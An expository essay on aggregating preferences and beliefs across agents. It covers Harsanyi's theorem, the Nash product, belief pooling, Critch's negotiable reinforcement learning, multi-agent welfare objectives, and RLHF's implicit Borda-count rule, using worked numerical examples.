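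Suppose person 1 wins the toss. If the group now multiplies utilities afresh, it will give all the money to person 2, because 10 × 3 is more than 12 × 2. But from the original standpoint, each person's expected utility also includes the half of the lottery that didn't happen, in which person 1 would have had 2 and person 2 would have had 12. The original product is therefore proportional to

(u₁ + 2)(u₂ + 12).

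An equal split of the money yields 14 × 14 = 196, while giving it all to person 2 yields 12 × 15 = 180. A group that maximises this product therefore splits the money equally, as planned.

The same method works for the couple. In the future that didn't happen, Ana would have had 0 and Ben 1, so after the job falls through they should maximise u(Ana) × [u(Ben) + 1]. Atlanta scores 0.3, a coin toss scores 0.1875 and Boston scores zero. In effect, they have moved Ben's zero point down by 1 to account for the chance he had. A couple that does this never pays the second fee or tosses the coin twice.

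Gustafsson objects that a group has to decide how far back to look, and that any starting point seems arbitrary. Suppose that, before California came up, Ana had an even chance of a job in Paris, worth 0.6 to her and nothing to Ben. That fell through, and then so did California. The couple's decision now depends on where they start counting, even though their tastes stay the same. If they ignore the past, they toss a coin. If they count from just before the news about California, they choose Atlanta. If they count from before the news about Paris, they choose Boston, which has a product of 0.113, against 0.094 for Atlanta and 0.105 for the toss.

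Epstein and Segal leave the starting time and the initial weights open, so their method keeps a group consistent only after the group has settled both. If each decision-maker starts counting at the first choice they ever face, Ana and Ben may again end up with 10 each instead of 10.5 in the earlier example, because Ana might start only at the choice after heads and Ben only at the one after tails. Gustafsson objects to having everyone count from the beginning of time instead, because some people might never have been born, and it isn't clear that they had any expected well-being at that point.

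Ben may also not cooperate, since Atlanta gives him nothing and the chance that was supposed to make up for this has gone. Refusing the trader's offer protects the couple from being exploited, but it doesn't give Ben a reason to go.

### Putting the job offer into the outcome

A critic of Garrabrant's argument, who supplied the utilities used here, thinks the couple can be fair without breaking the axiom by treating a move to Atlanta after a job offer and a move there without one as different outcomes. The critic's joint utility function is meant to use Ben's utilities if the offer comes and Ana's if it doesn't. The couple maximises the function's expected value by moving to California if the offer comes and to Atlanta if it doesn't. The same plan maximises the product when the chance of an offer is even.

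The critic's function doesn't reproduce the couple's other choices. When an offer is impossible, the couple would choose Atlanta for certain under the function but a coin toss under the product. Their decision under the product also depends on how likely the offer was, while the function includes only whether it came. To match the product in every case, we would have to include the chances themselves in the outcomes, so that living in Boston after a fair toss counts as a different outcome from living there after no toss.

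The function also breaks the Pareto condition. Suppose there is a 50% chance of an offer. Under the first plan, the couple goes to Atlanta if the offer comes and Boston if it doesn't. Under the second, they do the reverse. Both plans give an even chance of each city, so Ana and Ben are indifferent, but the function assigns 0 to the first plan and 0.4 to the second. Harsanyi's theorem implies that some such conflict must arise, because the function obeys the expected utility axioms but isn't a weighted sum of the members' utilities. We could avoid the conflict by assuming that Ana and Ben themselves care about how they came to live in a city, but then their utilities would differ from those in the example.

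If we may redescribe outcomes however we like, no pattern of choices can violate the axiom. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses a limit proposed by John Broome, who would distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Under that limit, the couple obeys the axiom if caring about fair chances is rational and violates it otherwise. Diamond and Harsanyi disagreed about whether it is rational. Schwarz rejects the limit because someone might irrationally prefer one outcome to another and even pay to get it. On his view, we can describe the outcomes in terms of whatever the couple cares about, but we can't tell from the description whether they are right to care about it.

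### Matching products with sums

In any single decision, the two rules are closer than the dispute suggests. Results known as geometric utilitarianism show that when a group can use lotteries, every Pareto-optimal option maximises the weighted sum of utilities for some set of weights and the weighted product for some set, possibly a different one.

There is a simple formula for converting between them. Suppose an option gives person i a positive utility pᵢ and maximises the sum with weights wᵢ. It then maximises the product with weights

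vᵢ = wᵢpᵢ/(w₁p₁ + … + wₙpₙ).

To see why, choose units in which everyone's utility at this option is 1, as in Garrabrant's argument about the utilitarian and the egalitarian. The weights in the sum are then proportional to the vᵢ, so by the same argument no option has a higher product.

When the job is impossible, weights of 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben give both cities the same weighted sum, 1.5. The fair toss gives Ana 0.15 and Ben 0.25, so wᵢpᵢ is 0.75 for each and their weights in the product are equal. But under the sum, every lottery between the cities ties at these weights, so the toss is no better than the others, and a slight change to either weight makes one city the outright winner. With the product, the lottery changes smoothly. Raising Ana's weight from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the probability of Atlanta from 50 to 60 percent. This makes the product more useful to people who want to negotiate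 a compromise.

However, these results don't support the product in the way that Harsanyi's theorem supports the sum. Harsanyi's theorem provides a single set of weights for every decision. Here, we find the weights after seeing which option the group chose, and another decision may need different ones. When the couple tosses the coin, they act as if they were adding utilities with a weight of 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben. When they choose Atlanta because of the chance of California, the matching weights are 10 and 3. The formula doubles Ana's relative weight because Ben's expected utility has doubled.

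### What would settle the matter

The conflict mostly disappears if Ana and Ben can compensate each other. Suppose they can transfer utility one for one. They could agree on Boston if the job falls through, with Ben transferring 0.2 to Ana on average. Her expected utility would be 0.2 and his 0.55, so both would be better off than under the Atlanta plan. Garrabrant agrees that a couple in this position should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards. He chose where to live as his example because such a big decision is hard to compensate for.

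Where compensation isn't possible, the group must first decide whether fair chances matter apart from what people end up with. If they don't, it has little reason to give up the axiom. If they do, the group also needs a way to keep its promises and an agreed time from which to count everyone's luck. A couple making one large decision can plausibly have both. A government is much less likely to have either if it applies the same objective for decades, through officials who never met and to people who weren't born when it started. Without them, it risks the kind of loss that Gustafsson describes, in which everyone does worse.

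## Combining agents who disagree about facts as well as goals

The couple choosing a city agreed about Ben's chance of getting the job, and Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone accepts the same probabilities. When people disagree about probabilities, they can all want the same option for reasons that can't all be right. The Pareto condition still requires the group to choose that option, but it is less clear that the group should.

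### Agreeing for incompatible reasons

Dietrich retells a story by the economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler about two gentlemen deciding whether to fight a duel. Calling it off is worth 0 to both. The first gentleman assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing. The second assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing, because he doesn't mind dying. Each is 85 percent sure that he would win. The duel is therefore worth 0.85 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 to the first gentleman and 0.85 to the second, so both want to fight.

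Suppose a friend has to decide for them and averages their utilities. The average is 0.5 if the first gentleman wins and −2 if the second does, so the duel is worth fighting only if the first gentleman's chance of winning is above 80 percent. He thinks it is 85 percent, but his opponent thinks it is 15 percent. If the friend also averages their probabilities, to get 50 percent, the duel has an expected utility of −0.75, and the friend calls it off even though both men want to fight.

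In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (written in 1997), Mongin (2015) argues that the friend may do this. He calls an agreement spurious when people share a preference but not the reasons for it. He argues that a bare preference gives an outside decision-maker no reason to act. If everyone in a town wants a new bridge, they may not have considered how it will redirect trade. The decision-maker needs to know why they want it, and can adopt their reasons if the townspeople all share them. The gentlemen's reasons contradict each other, so nobody can adopt both sets, even though each man may have reasoned well from his own beliefs.

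Mongin separates preferences from decisions to answer the obvious objection that it is presumptuous to overrule a unanimous group. Citizens who vote unanimously for something have a claim to get it because they have the authority to decide, not because they prefer it. Voters can even elect a president unanimously for tactical reasons when many of them would rather have someone else. So the gentlemen may have a right to fight, but a friend who is asked what would be best for them doesn't have to recommend it.

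Mongin also proved in 1995 that when members' beliefs differ, a group generally can't both maximise expected utility and satisfy the Pareto condition in full. Dietrich responds by weakening the Pareto condition. The AI researcher Andrew Critch keeps it and lets the members' weights change over time.

### Two ways to average beliefs

A group that maximises expected utility needs probabilities of its own. Suppose Ana again thinks a coin is 60 percent likely to land heads, Ben thinks 10 percent, and they have equal weights. The linear pool gives heads 35 percent, as it did when they bet. The logarithmic pool takes the geometric means, √(0.6 × 0.1) = 0.245 for heads and √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6 for tails, and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives heads 29 percent.

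The logarithmic pool is closer to Ben's opinion because his is more extreme. If he were certain of tails, the logarithmic pool would give tails 100 percent, whatever Ana thought, while the linear pool would still give heads 30 percent.

The two pools also respond differently to evidence. Suppose a bystander who glimpsed the coin says it landed heads, and Ana and Ben agree that this report is twice as likely if the coin landed heads as if it landed tails. By Bayes' rule, Ana's estimate rises to 75 percent and Ben's to 18 percent. The group can pool these new estimates or apply Bayes' rule to its earlier pooled estimate.

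| Pool | Before the report | Members update, then pool | Group updates its earlier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 35% | 47% | 52% |
| Logarithmic | 29% | 45% | 45% |

The logarithmic pool gives the same answer whether the group combines its members' beliefs before or after updating on new evidence. It takes the geometric mean of the members' odds, so evidence that doubles every member's odds also doubles the group's.

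With the linear pool, the two answers match only if weight shifts towards whoever thought the report more likely, in this case Ana. Wealth shifts in the same way in a market of Kelly bettors.

An advantage of the linear pool is that its estimate for heads doesn't depend on how we group the outcomes. Suppose we divide tails into two outcomes, tails on a rainy day and tails on a dry day. If the coin lands tails, Ana is 90 percent sure that the day will be rainy, while Ben is 90 percent sure that it will be dry. Neither has changed their mind about the coin, and the linear pool still gives heads 35 percent. But the logarithmic pool raises heads from 29 percent to 40 percent, because Ana and Ben each think one of the two new outcomes is unlikely. Both pools pass the merging test, so how we group the people doesn't affect either one.

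Dietrich thinks this advantage is smaller in practice than it looks. When we describe the possibilities in more detail, people often become aware of something new and revise their own probabilities. A linear average of their opinions will then change as well.

### A group that follows Bayes' rule

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler made the best-known case for linear pooling of beliefs in 2004. They applied the Pareto condition only to options whose results depend on events to which everyone assigns the same probability. They proved that the group must then average both utilities and probabilities linearly.

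Dietrich has two objections. One is that people can agree about a probability for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone believes that leaving the European Union will harm Britain's economy. Some believe it because they think the government's advisers said so and were honest, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken. Their agreement about the economy is then no more well founded than the agreement about the duel.

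The other objection is that a group with linear beliefs can't keep to its plans. In the full version of the duel, the second gentleman could win because he is stronger or because he has a better weapon.

| | First gentleman is stronger | Second gentleman is stronger | Second gentleman has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman's belief | 85% | 5% | 10% |
| Second gentleman's belief | 15% | 15% | 70% |
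| Linear pool | 50% | 10% | 40% |

The friend plans what to do if there turns out to be no better weapon. Given that news, the first gentleman's chance under the linear pool is 50/60, or 83 percent, which is above the required 80, so the friend plans to let them fight. When the news arrives, the gentlemen update their beliefs to 94 percent and 50 percent. The average is now 72 percent, so the friend calls off the duel. Under the logarithmic pool, the chance is 80.5 percent both in the plan and after the news, so the duel goes ahead.

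Dietrich's theorem identifies every method of combining preferences that meets four conditions:

1. The group maximises expected utility at any given time.
2. When all the members learn something, the group's new preferences are its old ones conditional on what they learned.
3. If the members agree about the probability of every event and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
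4. The group's preferences change continuously with the members' preferences.

The third condition is a much weaker form of the Pareto condition. It applies only when the agents agree on all the facts, so it can't require the group to act on a spurious agreement. When there are at least three possible states of the world, a method meets all four conditions only if it combines utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a logarithmic pool.

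The weighted sum comes from Harsanyi's theorem, which applies whenever the members have the same beliefs. The second condition extends the weighted sum to cases where their beliefs differ, because learning facts never changes the group's utilities.

To see why beliefs must combine geometrically, suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of the two states' probabilities unchanged, both for each member and for the group. The group's ratio can therefore depend only on the members' ratios for these two states, through some function f. Dietrich shows that f is the same for every pair of states. If we bring in a third state, r, the ratio of s to t times the ratio of t to r equals the ratio of s to r. This holds for the group as well as for each member, so f must turn products into products. The continuous functions that do this have the form

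f(x₁, …, xₙ) = x₁^β₁ × … × xₙ^βₙ,

and the exponents must add up to 1 if the group is to keep a belief that everyone shares. The result is the logarithmic pool. The argument needs a third state, and with only two the theorem fails. Learning which of two states is true settles the matter completely, so the second condition hardly restricts how the group combines beliefs, and linear pooling is also possible.

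Dietrich's rule gives each member two weights, one for beliefs and one for utilities. A family could give a doctor's beliefs about an illness far more weight than anyone else's and still count everyone's wishes equally. Neither weight changes when people's beliefs change. The drawback is that the group sometimes refuses what all its members want, as it does with the duel before the news about the weapon.

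### Letting influence follow accuracy

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, asks what would happen if the group never refused such an offer. Suppose Ana and Ben own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each assigns a utility of 30 to a whole cake, 20 to half and 0 to none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ana is 90 percent sure it will be red and Ben is 90 percent sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake in half, each gets 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Ana when the cake is red and to Ben when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this plan.

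Agents who disagree about a fact can in effect bet on it. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. The answer doesn't affect any important decision they face, but whoever holds the money now has to find out which year is right.

A robot that adds their utilities with fixed weights can't carry out the cake plan. If Ana's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, it splits every cake. Outside that range, it gives every cake to the same person. The robot can carry out the plan only if it changes the weights when it sees the cake.

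Critch's theorem gives the size of the change. The plan must satisfy the Pareto condition when Ana and Ben each judge it by their own beliefs. Every such plan maximises

w(Ana) × E_Ana[u(Ana)] + w(Ben) × E_Ben[u(Ben)]

for some pair of weights, where each expectation uses that person's own probabilities. We can divide each expectation into parts, one for each thing the robot might observe. Ana's part for an observation o is

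w(Ana) × P_Ana(o) × E_Ana[u(Ana) given o].

After observing o, the robot should therefore act as if Ana's weight were w(Ana) × P_Ana(o), and likewise for Ben. If they start with equal weights and the cake is red, Ana's weight becomes nine times Ben's. Giving her the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 20. Over many observations, influence shifts to whoever predicted them better. If everyone has the same beliefs, their relative weights never change and the objective is still Harsanyi's weighted sum.

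The result extends to any number of owners, and we can merge them one at a time in any order. Their beliefs and goals stay separate after merging, so the merged unit has no single belief about the cake. Mathematically, the robot behaves as if either Ana or Ben is right about both how the world works and which goals to pursue, and it is unsure which of them it is. Critch calls this a fiction, because evidence about a cake's colour is not evidence about whose goals are right.

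In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) tested a simple agent of this kind on a grid that represents a frozen lake. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move fails 20 percent of the time. In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second owner had given eight successes in a row a probability of 0.8⁸, or 17 percent, so the first owner's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell permanently to zero.

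### Whether being wrong should cost people their say

The argument for shifting weights is that everyone agrees to it. If Ana and Ben don't let the robot settle their bet, each gives up something they wanted. Critch hopes that better terms will also make people more willing to share a powerful machine instead of building rival ones.

But Ana and Ben's agreement is spurious in Mongin's sense. If the true chance of a red cake is p, Ana's expected utility is 30p and Ben's is 30(1 − p). These add up to 30, so they can't both reach the 20 that each would get from an even split. Whatever p is, the plan makes at least one of them worse off in expectation than sharing. An adviser with any single estimate of p would therefore have to tell at least one of them not to sign.

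The bet also makes the weight given to a person's interests depend on how accurate their beliefs are, though the two have little to do with each other. For example, a person who misjudges the colour of a cake is no less hungry. Giving good forecasters more weight in the group's beliefs, which Dietrich's separate weights allow, is enough if the aim is to use the best information. People's mistakes about facts are no reason to count their interests less if the aim is to protect those interests.

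Consent carries more weight when people could have walked away and understood what they were agreeing to. Two companies that draw up a joint venture meet both conditions, but a child whose parents made the bet does not. Even the companies may not know enough to give informed consent. Critch assumes the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Ben is wrong only because Ana has seen evidence that he hasn't, the rule penalises him for his ignorance. Critch suggests the owners might trade information for influence over the machine, but warns that they may have an incentive to misreport their beliefs.

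Losers may also try to back out, just as Ben no longer wanted to move to Atlanta after his job offer fell through. In a simulation by Desai and colleagues, the second owner, who lost, stayed hopeful until the agent turned towards goal 1, and then expected much less reward. The owners could limit such losses by fixing part of each person's weight and letting only the rest depend on predictions, just as Ana could protect $50 by never betting it. Each owner would expect to gain somewhat less, but no run of bad forecasts could leave either of them without influence.

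### Agents as probability distributions

Dietrich and Critch keep a person's beliefs separate from their goals. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, merge the two. In their model, an agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, and it gives high probability to the outcomes it tries to bring about. An agent that likes cats, for example, gives high probability to seeing itself stroke one. A group of agents acts on the logarithmic pool of its members' distributions.

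An agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. To find out whether agent i gains by joining a group, Lee and colleagues compare its average welfare under the group's distribution P with its average under its own distribution Pᵢ:

gain = E_P[log Pᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

With only two outcomes, a group can't make one member better off without making another worse off. Suppose Ana gives the beach 60 percent and the mountains 40, while Ben gives them 10 and 90. If xᵢ is an agent's probability for the beach and x is the pool's, the gain simplifies to

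(x − xᵢ) × log[xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)].

An agent therefore gains only if the pool favours the agent's preferred outcome more strongly than the agent does. The pool always lies between the two agents, here at 29 percent, so Ana loses 0.13 and Ben loses 0.42. If both had favoured the beach, the less enthusiastic one would have gained and the other would have lost.

With three outcomes, everyone can gain. Suppose Ana and Ben both strongly favour the city but have different second choices:

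| | City | Beach | Mountains | Gain for each person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 9% | 1% | |
| Ben | 90% | 1% | 9% | |
| Logarithmic pool | 94% | 3% | 3% | +0.04 |
| Linear pool | 90% | 5% | 5% | −0.09 |

The logarithmic pool reduces the chance of the outcomes Ana and Ben disagree about and raises the chance of the one they both like. The linear pool can't do this because it is equivalent to choosing a member at random and following that member's distribution, so Ana risks getting Ben's second choice. Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling never benefits one member without harming another, however many outcomes there are. Some groups are so incompatible that no weights would make logarithmic pooling benefit every member.

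### When the whole gains and its parts lose

Lee and colleagues also consider agents made up of parts. Suppose one part of Ana likes the beach as much as the city, and another part wants almost only the city. Each part has half of Ana's weight, and their logarithmic pool is Ana's distribution. Pooling the two parts directly with Ben gives the same group distribution as pooling Ana with Ben, because the exponents multiply as they do in the merging test.

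| | City | Beach | Mountains | Gain from joining Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana as a whole | 90% | 9% | 1% | +0.04 |
| Beach-loving part | 49.7% | 49.7% | 0.6% | −0.12 |
| City-loving part | 97.9% | 1.0% | 1.1% | −0.19 |

Ana gains by joining Ben, but both of her parts lose. The beach-loving part loses because the group gives the beach only a 3 percent chance, and the city-loving part loses because the group favors the city less strongly than that part does. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that a group can benefit all its members and still harm one of the new parts after a split that leaves the group's decisions unchanged. A method can therefore be partition-robust without the consent of everyone inside each agent. Ana's agreement to join Ben doesn't show that her parts would agree, just as a country's signature on a treaty doesn't show that its regions would.

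If the parts are exact copies of Ana or differ from her only slightly, they share in her gain. But they need not be this similar, because any distribution that gives every outcome some probability can be split into any number of different parts. Whenever a group benefits all its members, at least one member can be split in a way that leaves a part worse off. A group that needed the consent of every conceivable part could therefore never form, so someone has to decide which parts count.

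### Whether a distribution can stand for a goal

Lee and colleagues give two reasons for treating a distribution as a goal. First, developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of the text in their training data. Second, utilities can be converted into probabilities and back in a standard way. If each outcome's probability is proportional to exp(utility), the logarithm of that probability equals the utility, apart from a constant. The logarithmic pool is then the same as Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities.

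The training argument is weaker than it sounds, because a model trained to predict its data well doesn't necessarily want the data to occur. For example, a good model of crime novels assigns a high probability to murders. People also expect things they don't want. If Ben expects rain but hopes for sun, a single distribution can't represent both.

Lee and colleagues first define welfare as a separate function that need not match an agent's probabilities. Under that definition, two outcomes are enough for everyone to gain. Suppose Ana is almost sure that they will go to the beach but would rather go to the mountains, while Ben is almost sure that they will go to the mountains but would rather go to the beach. The pool gives each destination 50 percent, so the destination each of them prefers is more likely than they had thought. The impossibility result for two outcomes therefore depends on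 assuming that agents want what they predict.

Even if Ana wants what she predicts, her own distribution isn't the best one for her by this welfare measure. She would gain 0.25 if the city were certain, because it is her most likely outcome and so has the highest log-probability. Some of the benefit of joining a group therefore comes from acting more decisively, which Ana could have done alone.

Converting utilities into probabilities also brings back the problem of units. Ana's original utilities of 10 for the beach, 6 for the city and 0 for the mountains give the beach a probability of 98 percent. Dividing all three by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged but lowers that probability to 49 percent. The distribution therefore depends on the choice of unit, and multiplying Ben's utilities by 1,000 would let him dominate the pool just as he dominated the sum.

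Lee and colleagues present their model as a theoretical baseline and don't claim to have found such parts inside any real network. These objections don't affect the finding that a compatible split leaves the pool unchanged, because that finding follows from how multiplication works, whether the distributions represent beliefs, goals or both. The findings about who gains and who loses do depend on how good the welfare measure is.

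## What follows for AI systems that serve or contain many agents

Developers of AI systems also have to choose joint objectives, though they don't always notice it. A system that delivers parcels to many towns has to weigh the towns against each other, and a chatbot trained on thousands of people's opinions has to combine those opinions somehow. Researchers have tested several joint objectives in simulations, but for systems made of many copies of one model, we mostly have to rely on arithmetic and argument.

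### One learner with many reward signals

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn as much reward as possible, and the reward is usually a single number. If a delivery company rewards its system for each completed delivery, the system may neglect the towns that are hardest to reach. If the engineers then raise the reward for those towns, the system may neglect others instead. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) start from this example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. They give the learner a separate reward for each user and have it maximise Nash welfare, weighting users equally and measuring each user's welfare from a baseline of zero reward.

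Fan and colleagues take the geometric mean of users' rewards within each run, then average over runs. A policy that gives two users 0.49 each for certain therefore scores higher than a coin toss that gives one user 1 and the other nothing, because the geometric mean is zero whichever way the coin lands. This objective obeys the independence axiom but violates the Pareto condition, because each user's expected reward is slightly higher with the toss, at 0.5.

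This version is also hard to compute. Dividing indivisible objects among people is a special case, in which each step presents one object and each action gives it to one user. Even getting very close to the highest Nash welfare is intractable in that case, so it is also intractable for the learner in general. The learner also needs a memory, because a shopping assistant can't share out desserts fairly over time if it has no record of whose favourite it bought last week.

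Fan and colleagues built an algorithm with such a memory and tested it in two small simulated worlds. In the first, where a taxi served several routes, their algorithm achieved the highest Nash welfare of the methods they compared and the second-highest total reward. A learner that maximised a weighted sum got the highest total reward by concentrating on the shortest routes, but no choice of weights made it serve every route. In the second, where the task was to gather gold, gems and swords, the weighted-sum learner tended to neglect swords. When the researchers raised the reward for a sword to 50, it gathered swords and ignored gems, while their algorithm kept gathering much the same mix.

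Scale invariance predicts this stability, though it isn't exact here. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each user's total before taking logarithms, which in effect moves the zero point.

Changing the list of users can change what the learner does, even if its objective is scale-invariant. Suppose a taxi serves three routes, and the reward on each is proportional to the time spent there. With equal weights, maximising Nash welfare gives each route a third of the time. If the operator starts recording one route's morning and evening passengers as two users, that route gets half the time, unless each of the two users is given half the original weight. A plain sum wouldn't need this correction, because the two new rewards add up to the old one.

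### Seven learners and a polluted river

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) put seven learning agents with partly conflicting interests, each with its own neural networks, into a simulated world called CleanUp. An agent earns reward only by picking apples, but apples stop growing if the river gets too dirty, and no agent can clean and pick at the same time. Each agent would do best if the others did the cleaning.

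Agent i maximises

log Vᵢ + α × (the sum of log Vⱼ over the other agents),

where V is an agent's expected total reward and α is its level of altruism. When α is 1, all seven agents maximise Nash welfare. Xu and colleagues compared this with agents that all maximise the plain sum of rewards.

By the end of training, the agents maximising Nash welfare picked about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. The agents maximising the sum picked about 40, and only two of the seven learned to harvest. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (extreme inequality), was near 0.8.

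This is weaker evidence against adding than it looks. Every apple is worth the same, so 120 apples are also three times as good as 40 by the utilitarian standard. The agents that were supposed to maximise the sum failed to do so. Xu and colleagues explain that each of these agents receives credit for everyone's apples, whatever it did, and so struggles to learn which of its own actions help. The logarithm reduces this problem because it divides the signal from each agent's reward by the reward that agent expects. An extra apple for an agent that expects 2 therefore counts ten times as much as an extra apple for one that expects 20.

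The result therefore shows that Nash welfare can be easier to learn from, at least with this algorithm. Xu and colleagues suggest repeating the utilitarian test with newer algorithms. They also note that apples were not scarce in their set-up and that they have no proof that the learning converges. When they varied α, the harvest was largest at 0.7, and full altruism produced the smallest harvest and the least equality.

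When a formula uses the logarithms of payoffs, the amount of altruism needed for cooperation depends on where the payoff scale puts zero. Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 2, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. By Xu and colleagues' formula, cooperation becomes stable once the level of altruism, α, reaches log(4/3)/log(3/1), or 0.26. Adding 10 to every payoff raises this threshold to 0.44, although the players' preferences are the same. With plain payoffs instead of logarithms, the threshold is 0.5 in both cases.

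Whether the unequal harvest is a failure depends on who counts as an agent. If the seven were one farmer's robots, the farmer would care about the 40 apples but not about which robots picked them. Grouping agents also changes their objectives when α is below 1. Two agents that merge give each other's reward full weight instead of α, so they give relatively less weight to the rewards of the other five.

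### What preference training adds up

Most chatbots learn partly from people's comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give every answer a score that predicts these choices, and the chatbot then learns to produce answers with high scores. In the usual version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer y to answer z is

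σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and r is the score.

This procedure treats disagreement as noise around a single right answer. When people really do disagree, it becomes a voting rule. With plenty of data and no limits on the score each answer can have, that rule is the Borda count, which dates from the 18th century and ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, training adjusts the scores until the average win rate they predict for each answer equals its average win rate in the data. The predicted win rate rises with the score, so answers that won more often get higher scores. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) also treats this equivalence with the Borda count as established.

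The implicit joint objective is therefore an average of win rates, which is neither the sum nor the product of people's utilities. It depends on which answers happen to be in the comparison. Suppose people ask a chatbot where to go on holiday. Seventy percent of them rank the city first, then the beach, then the mountains. The other 30 percent rank the beach first, then the mountains, then the city. The average win rates are:

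| Answer | Three answers | With a second mountain answer | Beach lovers give half the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Beach | 65% | 77% | 75% |
| Mountains | 15% | 27% | 25% |

With three answers, the city has the highest score. If the data also include a reworded copy of the mountain answer, and people split evenly between the two versions, the beach overtakes the city. Nobody has changed their mind, and 70 percent still like the city best. The beach gains because everyone prefers it to the mountains, and it now beats two mountain answers instead of one.

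The last column shows what happens if the smaller group does more of the labelling. Each label counts once, so a group's weight is its share of the labels, whatever its share of the population. Here the beach wins once beach lovers supply more than a third of the labels. A thousand labels from one AI model count as much as one label each from a thousand people.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) predicts that this kind of averaging will dilute the wishes of large groups and erase rare but important preferences. It also predicts that people who understand the rule could influence the result through the labels and comparisons they provide. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) cites earlier work showing that RLHF's rankings often go against majority preferences, as in the second column.

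Many developers first replace each set of labels with the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues point out that this amounts to a different rule, which ranks answers by how many of their pairwise contests they win. Under this rule the city wins in the first two columns, but the training data no longer record whether a majority was 51 percent or 99 percent. As in the playground vote, the result may depend on how the labellers are divided into panels.

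### Near-duplicate answers

The second mountain answer is a realistic problem, because language models often write the same answer in many slightly different ways. In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) prove that adding a near-duplicate can substantially change the scores from standard RLHF, however close the duplicate is to the original. Their remedy resembles the merging test, applied to answers instead of agents. They weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that lie closer to it than to any other answer in the data. Two near-duplicates then split roughly the weight that one would have had. In the holiday example, each mountain answer would get half a weight, and the city would lead again by 70 to 65.

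Procaccia and colleagues tried standard training and the weighted method on the request "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the answers and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training scored romance highest on the original data, but art highest after near-duplicates were added. The weighted method gave about the same scores on both sets. The researchers present this as an illustration and don't claim that near-duplicates are a common problem in practice. They note that ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall so neatly into three groups.

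The weights also require a measure of how similar two answers are. Halpern and colleagues observe that developers no longer need to find duplicates but do need to decide when answers count as close. Two holiday suggestions that differ only in price might be near-duplicates to a rich traveller and quite different to a poor one.

Another failure arises because real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, so changing one answer's score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can score an answer above one that everyone prefers, which violates even the Pareto condition for options without risk. This happens when getting that comparison wrong lets the model fit the other comparisons better.

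### What comparisons can't reveal

To train a chatbot to maximise Nash welfare instead, developers would first have to know how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person can't reveal this, because each answer wins half the time whether the population is indifferent between the two or evenly and bitterly divided.

A second comparison from each person helps, because people with strong preferences tend to be more consistent than people who are indifferent. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. A developer could then maximise a sum, a product or any other function of those preferences.

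With one comparison each, even maximising the sum is only possible approximately. Researchers measure the loss by distortion, which is the highest average utility that a single policy could achieve divided by what the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, and people choose between answers with probability σ(β × the difference in utility). When β is large, people nearly always pick the answer they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, so their choices reveal little about how much they care. For large β, the distortion of standard RLHF is at least about β. The best possible figure is

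(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

which is 1.08 when β is 1 and about 2.5 when β is 5. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) shows that the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit if developers don't draw the pairs of answers independently.

A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible figure. It looks for a policy, possibly a random mixture of answers, that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons by the whole population. Despite its name, it doesn't maximise Nash welfare. In the holiday example it would choose the city, however many mountain answers were added. In general, exact duplicates don't affect it, but near-duplicates can.

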